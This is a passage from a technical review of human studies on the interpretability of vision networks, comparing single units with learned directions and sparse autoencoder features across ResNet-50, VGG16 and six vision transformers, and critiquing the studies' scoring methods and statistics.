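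SemanticLens includes a small example of training for interpretability. Dreyer and colleagues added a training penalty that encourages neurons to be active less often, and all of their interpretability measures improved. But these measures are computed, and their agreement with people was established on other networks, so it may not hold for networks trained with the penalty. A convincing test would have people assess units from networks trained with and without the penalty, using a task that requires more than judging image similarity, such as predicting how covering part of a photograph would affect a unit.

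## Testing sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons

Most of the experiments so far tested single units. This assumes that each feature of a network corresponds to one unit, so that the photographs that most strongly activate a unit share a theme. If superposition is common, this assumption is wrong, and people may score poorly only because most units respond to mixtures of clear features.

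Bau and colleagues found that units match human concepts much better than random directions do. Directions learned from the network's activations might match them better still. Klindt and colleagues reported signs of this for their clusters, but they used only automatic measures.

### Units against learned directions

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues made the comparison with human raters in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2026), first released as *Local vs distributed representations* (2024). They started from 80 ResNet-50 units from the nine-model study, but replaced some with the equivalent unit one layer later because their method requires non-negative activations.

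For each unit, they took the 300 photographs that activate it most and recorded the layer's activations on them in a matrix $A$, with one row per photograph. They then approximated this matrix as a product of two smaller ones:

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \; \lVert A - U W^{\top} \rVert_F$$

Each of the ten columns of $W$ is a direction in the layer's activation space, and $U$ gives the strength of each direction in each photograph. This method is called non-negative matrix factorization. Because no entry can be negative, directions cannot cancel each other out, which tends to make them sparse. The method is simpler than a sparse autoencoder but has the same purpose.

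If a unit responds to cats and cars, the factorization might find one direction for cats and another for cars. The researchers kept only the direction that was strongest on the most photographs, ranked images by it, and used those images in the matching task.

They also ran a version that made it harder for participants to answer by ruling out an object class. They chose minimal references with the same ImageNet labels as the maximal ones, or from the same broader category where that was impossible. They also used this version to test a second network, VGG16. The table gives the share of correct answers from the 392 participants who passed the checks, with 95% margins.

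| Network | References | Units | Learned directions | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 78.8 ± 1.5% | 83.5 ± 1.4% | 4.7 |
| ResNet-50 | Classes matched | 76.2 ± 1.6% | 85.1 ± 1.4% | 8.9 |
| VGG16 | Classes matched | 77.1 ± 1.6% | 81.5 ± 1.5% | 4.4 |

Learned directions did better each time. In the second experiment, people made over a third fewer mistakes with them. The advantage did not shrink when the researchers matched the classes, so it probably doesn't come from directions being easier to guess by object class. (They acknowledge that the matching only partly worked.)

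The advantage also grew with depth. Scores for learned directions correlated with layer depth in both networks (0.35 and 0.38), while the trends for units were weaker and not significant after correction.

### What the advantage consists of

Some of the improvement may come from how the method groups photographs. A unit's top photographs all strongly activate that one unit, while photographs that score high on a learned direction share a pattern of activations across the layer. Photographs with similar activations across many units will tend to look more alike, even if the direction has no special role in the network. Running the same comparison on an untrained network would show how large this effect is.

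To test whether the directions matter to the network's output, the researchers set each one to zero and measured how far the score for the predicted class fell. The 2024 version reported that models rely significantly more on learned directions than on units. The revised version found no significant difference for ResNet-50 and a very small one for VGG16. So the directions were easier to understand than the units and about as important to the output.

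The experiment also tested only one direction per unit. It shows that people can recognize the most common theme among a unit's top photographs more easily than the whole mixture, but not that the other nine directions are clear or that all ten together explain the unit well. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* treats completeness as a separate requirement from interpretability. It reports that explanations of AlexNet based on neurons do worse on both than explanations based on principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most.

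Colin and colleagues also conclude that testing units could hide the fact that one model has clearer features than another. ResNet-50 and VGG16 scored about the same when tested on units, but ResNet-50 scored 3.6 points higher on learned directions. Its directions also line up less closely with single units than VGG16's do, which would fit with more superposition.

The evidence for this worry is thin, though the worry is reasonable. The reported p-value of 0.016 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. The margins of error account for differences between participants but not for the choice of roughly 80 units per network. In the nine-model study, the estimated margin for a difference between two models was about 4.5 points, which is larger than the 3.6-point difference. Comparing only two networks also can't show whether superposition explains the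 difference between them.

### Six newer models and two new tasks

If tests of units can hide clear features, newer models might be easier to understand after all. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* tested this possibility in six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, are supervised models, trained on labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, general-purpose networks that people adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions. All four are about the size of ViT-B.

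The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the last representation of each model. The autoencoder reconstructs the activation vector of each image patch from at most 38 features. It has 3,840 features for ViT-S and 7,680 for the other models, ten times as many as the layer has units.

Randomly chosen features from two models might have nothing to do with each other, so the researchers based the selection on a shared set of 559 ImageNet photographs, one for each of the broader classes behind the 1,000 labels. They trained a simple linear classifier on top of each model and estimated how much each feature contributed to its prediction $y$ for a photograph:

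$$\text{importance}_i = z_i \, \frac{\partial y}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. After removing features that were active on more than 10% of patches, they kept the three most important features for each photograph.

For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and a heatmap for each photograph. The heatmaps come from RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image many times and records how the feature's activation changes. Regions that raise the activation when visible appear bright.

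One group then saw a new photograph and clicked where they thought the feature was. This measures localizability. Another group wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. This measures semanticity, which an earlier version of the paper called nameability.

### How the score for a click works

The researchers compare each click with the RISE heatmap of the new photograph. Let $p$ be the share of pixels whose value is no higher than that of the clicked pixel, and let $p_\mu$ be the same share for the heatmap's mean value. The localizability score is then

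$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p}{2p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] \dfrac12 + \dfrac{p - p_\mu}{2(1 - p_\mu)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the mean lies at the 70th percentile ($p_\mu = 0.7$), a participant who clicks on a pixel at the 91st percentile scores $0.5 + 0.21/0.6 = 0.85$. A click at the 35th percentile scores $0.35/1.4 = 0.25$.

The formula is meant to put every feature on a scale where chance performance is 0.5. The earlier version of the paper claimed that a participant who clicks at random scores 0.5 on average. The current version drops that sentence and says only that clicks on above-average pixels score above 0.5, but it still treats 0.5 as chance.

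Random clicks do not generally average 0.5. The paper doesn't include this calculation, but it is short. If every pixel is equally likely, $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A click falls below the mean with probability $p_\mu$ and then scores 0.25 on average. Otherwise it scores 0.75 on average. The expected score is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[s] = 0.25\,p_\mu + 0.75\,(1 - p_\mu) = 0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$$

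This equals 0.5 only if $p_\mu = 0.5$, which means that the mean of the heatmap is also its median. A heatmap with one small bright spot has a mean well above its median, so random clicks score less than 0.5:

| Percentile of the mean | Average score of a random click | Score of a click at the 91st percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 70th | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 90th | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The last column shows that the scale also gives informed clicks lower scores when the bright region is small. The researchers report each model's median score instead of its average, but the median shifts in the same direction. Models with small, focused heatmaps are therefore at a disadvantage, yet they still tend to score highest in the results below. The flaw in the scale can't have produced their lead and may have understated it.

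A second problem could work the other way. People who have no idea what a feature is will probably click on the main object rather than at random. The features in this study were chosen for their importance in recognizing the photographs' classes, so many of them should be active on objects. These people could then score well above 0.5, as people could in the occlusion task by leaving the busier region uncovered. If the features of supervised models are active on the main object more often than those of other models, this habit favours supervised models.

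A control group that clicked on the same photographs without seeing any evidence about the features would provide a baseline for each model. Without these baselines, the data don't fully support the researchers' claim that participants must rely on real understanding.

### How the researchers scored descriptions

Semanticity has two scores. Plausibility measures whether a description fits the pictures. The researchers cut a small square around the brightest point of each of the nine heatmaps and used a CLIP model to turn the squares and the description into vectors. With $t$ for the description and $v_j$ for the squares, the score is

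$$P = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{j=1}^{9} \cos(t, v_j)$$

Using small squares rewards people for being specific. In the paper's example, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" get the same score on whole images, but the more exact phrase scores higher on the squares. Using squares instead of whole images makes little difference to the models' overall scores.

Cosine similarities between texts and images are low even for good matches. Scores range from about 0.13 to 0.35, and a description paired with the pictures of a different feature gets about 0.19.

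Agreement measures how similarly different people describe a feature. A language model turns their descriptions into vectors, and the score is the average similarity between pairs of vectors. Low agreement is good evidence that a feature is ambiguous, but people can agree and still be wrong, for example if they all name the same conspicuous object.

### Scores for the six models

The table lists the medians for localizability, plausibility and agreement, with localizability as a percentage, and the average confidence.

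| Model | Learned from | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

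ViT-B beats every foundation model on all three measures of interpretability. Testing sparse autoencoder features therefore showed no improvement in newer models, just as the nine-model study found no improvement when it tested units.

The earlier version of the paper stated that both supervised models beat all the foundation models. The current version mostly limits the claim to ViT-B, which is the same size as the foundation models. This is sensible because ViT-S, CLIP and DINOv3 are less than one point apart in localizability. The broader claim is better supported for descriptions. The researchers repeated the plausibility scoring with six other models that compare images with text, and both supervised models still scored higher than all four foundation models every time.

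The researchers conclude that neither captions nor learning from images alone can be the cause of the gap, since models of both kinds fall behind. They suggest that foundation models may develop "superhuman" features, which are useful for many tasks but make little sense to people. But the foundation models differ from each other by up to 8.7 points in localizability, more than the 6.3 points between ViT-B and CLIP. The differences between CLIP and SigLIP, or between DINOv3 and DINOv2, seem to matter at least as much as whether a model is a foundation model.

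The two supervised models also provide a rare comparison of one architecture at two sizes. The larger model scored 5.7 points higher in localizability and somewhat higher in agreement, with no difference in plausibility. This goes against a simple claim that larger models are harder to understand, though it is only one pair, and the autoencoders had dictionaries of different sizes. The researchers leave open whether the gap between supervised and foundation models would persist at larger scales.

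### Confidence and yes-or-no ratings

People were most confident when describing features of DINOv2, although it came last in localizability and agreement and second to last in plausibility. Their confidence was only 0.07 higher than for ViT-B on a five-point scale, so they seem to have been about as sure of DINOv2, the least interpretable model, as of ViT-B, the most interpretable. Across the six models, confidence was only weakly related to either measure of semanticity.

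*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of a supervised vision transformer, CLIP and DINOv2, then asked people whether the features looked interpretable. The researchers mixed features and neurons together, with 640 sets of pictures per layer, and hid which was which. Raters answered "yes" (1 point), "maybe" (0.5) or "no" (0) to whether each set was interpretable, and briefly explained why. The researchers rated the sets themselves, then recruited 16 people from outside the field to reduce the risk of bias.

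Both groups rated features as significantly more interpretable than neurons in every layer. The study compares features with neurons from the same networks and covers all depths, neither of which the six-model comparison does. Hiding the source of the pictures prevents raters from favouring features just because they expect them to be better.

But a "yes" only means that a rater saw a theme. As in the pilot study by Zhou and colleagues, raters didn't have to use that theme to predict anything. The DINOv2 result shows that people can be fairly confident about features they are relatively bad at locating. Both the ratings and the matching results of *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* indicate that learned directions are easier to understand than units, but the matching results are stronger evidence because participants could give wrong answers in the matching task.

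Ratings were also lower in the middle layers than in the early and late ones. Middle-layer features often represented things that took effort to identify, such as the narrow space between two objects or a vanishing point. The six-model study tested only each model's last representation, so its scores may not describe the features in those models' middle layers.

### Task performance and the spread of a feature

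*Capability ≠ Interpretability* takes its title from a comparison with three benchmarks. The researchers correlated each model's scores with its accuracy on ImageNet, with its ability to label every region of a scene, and with its ability to tell which patches belong to the same object. None of the correlations was significant:

| Benchmark | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
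| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Labelling regions | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Grouping patches | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |

The researchers call interpretability and task performance "largely orthogonal", meaning unrelated, but six models are too few to establish that. For a correlation of −0.48, the approximate 95% interval runs from −0.93 to 0.54, which includes both a strong trade-off and a moderate benefit. All six values for the first two benchmarks are negative, so a trade-off is at least as plausible as no relationship. The data do more or less rule out a strong tendency for better classifiers to have clearer features.

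A better predictor was locality, meaning how far a feature concentrates on a small part of the image. The researchers measured it on the heatmaps with the Hoyer index. For a heatmap $x$ with $n$ pixels,

$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x \rVert_1 / \lVert x \rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

where $\lVert x \rVert_1$ is the sum of the values and $\lVert x \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. $H$ is 0 if all pixels are equally bright and 1 if only one pixel is bright. If a share $f$ of the pixels is equally bright and the rest are dark, $H$ is about $1 - \sqrt{f}$. A feature that covers 4% of the image would get 0.8, and one that covers half of it would get about 0.3.

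Locality had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. The researchers' explanation is that a focused feature gives the viewer a visual anchor. If the heatmaps highlight only a beak in each photograph, the viewer has little doubt about what to look for, but if they highlight most of the scene, the viewer has to guess what the regions have in common.

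The index doesn't depend on where the bright pixels are, so a hundred scattered pixels count as much as a single patch of a hundred. The researchers also measured how well the heatmaps compress, since connected regions compress better than scattered dots. More compressible heatmaps were associated with higher scores, as expected, but only the correlation with agreement was significant.

In 2023, a related measure, local contrast in a unit's activation map, did not predict which units within a model people would find easier to interpret. This doesn't contradict the later result, which compares averages from six models, and those averages could rise together for some other reason. The six-model study has localizability scores for hundreds of features per model, so correlating locality with those scores within each model would be a much better test.

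DINOv3 offers some support for a causal link. Its training explicitly encourages local features, and it scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 on localizability. But the two models also differ in other ways, including patch size.

### Agreement with human similarity judgments

Another candidate was whether similarity in a model's representations matches human judgments of similarity. One can test this by showing people three images, asking which is the odd one out, and checking whether the same image is the odd one out in the model's representations. Some sets of images require coarse distinctions, such as between a buffalo, a spider and grass, while others require fine ones, such as between two species of butterfly.

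Agreement on fine distinctions did not predict interpretability, and agreement on coarse ones predicted it only partly. The correlations with all three measures were about 0.85 on the THINGS dataset, but on the Levels dataset they were between 0.6 and 0.71 and not significant.

*Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) presents the same result at a computational neuroscience conference. It uses the localizability answers of 228 participants, with the same test statistic as the longer paper, so it is not an independent replication. But it lists the figures for each model, so readers can check the correlations.

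The longer paper calls these Spearman correlations, which compare only the models' ranks, but the values for localizability match the Pearson formula, which uses the scores themselves. The rank correlation with coarse similarity is about 0.77 instead of the reported 0.84. With six models, it would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant, so this result is less secure than it appears. The rank correlation with ImageNet accuracy is about −0.75 instead of the reported −0.48. It is still not significant, but it makes "orthogonal" harder to defend. The reported 0.91 for locality can't be a rank correlation of six distinct values either, because the possible values jump from 0.89 to 0.94, though the correlation would be strong by either formula.

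A more direct test is to change a model's agreement with people and measure whether its interpretability changes. *Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?*, a workshop paper by Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), compared DINOv2 with a version further trained to match human similarity judgments. The retrained version was significantly more interpretable than both the original and DINOv3. Its features also tended to be more localized and less visually rich. This is better evidence than a correlation over six unrelated models, but it doesn't show whether agreement or locality explains the improvement, because the training changed both. The loss of richness suggests that some of the gain may come from features that represent less.

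### Heatmaps and photographs that may favour some models

All the localizability scores are based on the assumption that RISE heatmaps correctly show where a feature is. To check this, the researchers rescored the same clicks using heatmaps from HSIC, another method that perturbs the image.

| Model | Scored with RISE | Scored with HSIC |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 |
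| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 |

The researchers write that the broad order is preserved, and ViT-B does stay first, with SigLIP and DINOv2 still at the bottom. But ViT-B's lead over the best foundation model shrinks from 6.3 points to 1.4, and ViT-S drops behind both CLIP and DINOv3. The claim that features are easier to locate in supervised models therefore depends a good deal on the choice of heatmap. Participants had studied RISE heatmaps before they clicked, which probably explains why all the scores fell, but not why some fell further than others.

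The features an autoencoder finds depend partly on its random start. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder for each model from a different start, it recovered about 80% of the features for ViT-B but only about half for CLIP and DINOv3. Counting only the recovered features changed each model's localizability by at most 3.3 points, and the two supervised models still scored highest, so unstable features don't explain the ranking.

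What the autoencoders missed might matter more. They captured about 72% of the variation in ViT-B's activations and 90% in SigLIP's, so their features leave out more of what the supervised models represent. Nobody knows whether people would find the missing part clear. The researchers point out that models with nearly equal reconstruction can differ widely in localizability, so reconstruction isn't the only factor, but it could still have an effect.

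Finally, almost every step of the comparison relied on ImageNet, including the images for training the autoencoders, the 559 photographs for choosing features, and the labels used to determine which features were important. A supervised model learns to sort photographs into object classes, so its last representation should contain features that correspond closely to those classes, which are easy to point to and name. A foundation model has to represent many other things, such as the style of a drawing or the layout of a room, and the features that help a linear classifier name the object may not be its clearest ones. Repeating the study with other photographs, and with features chosen for a task such as labelling the regions of a scene, would show how much of the supervised models' lead comes from ImageNet.
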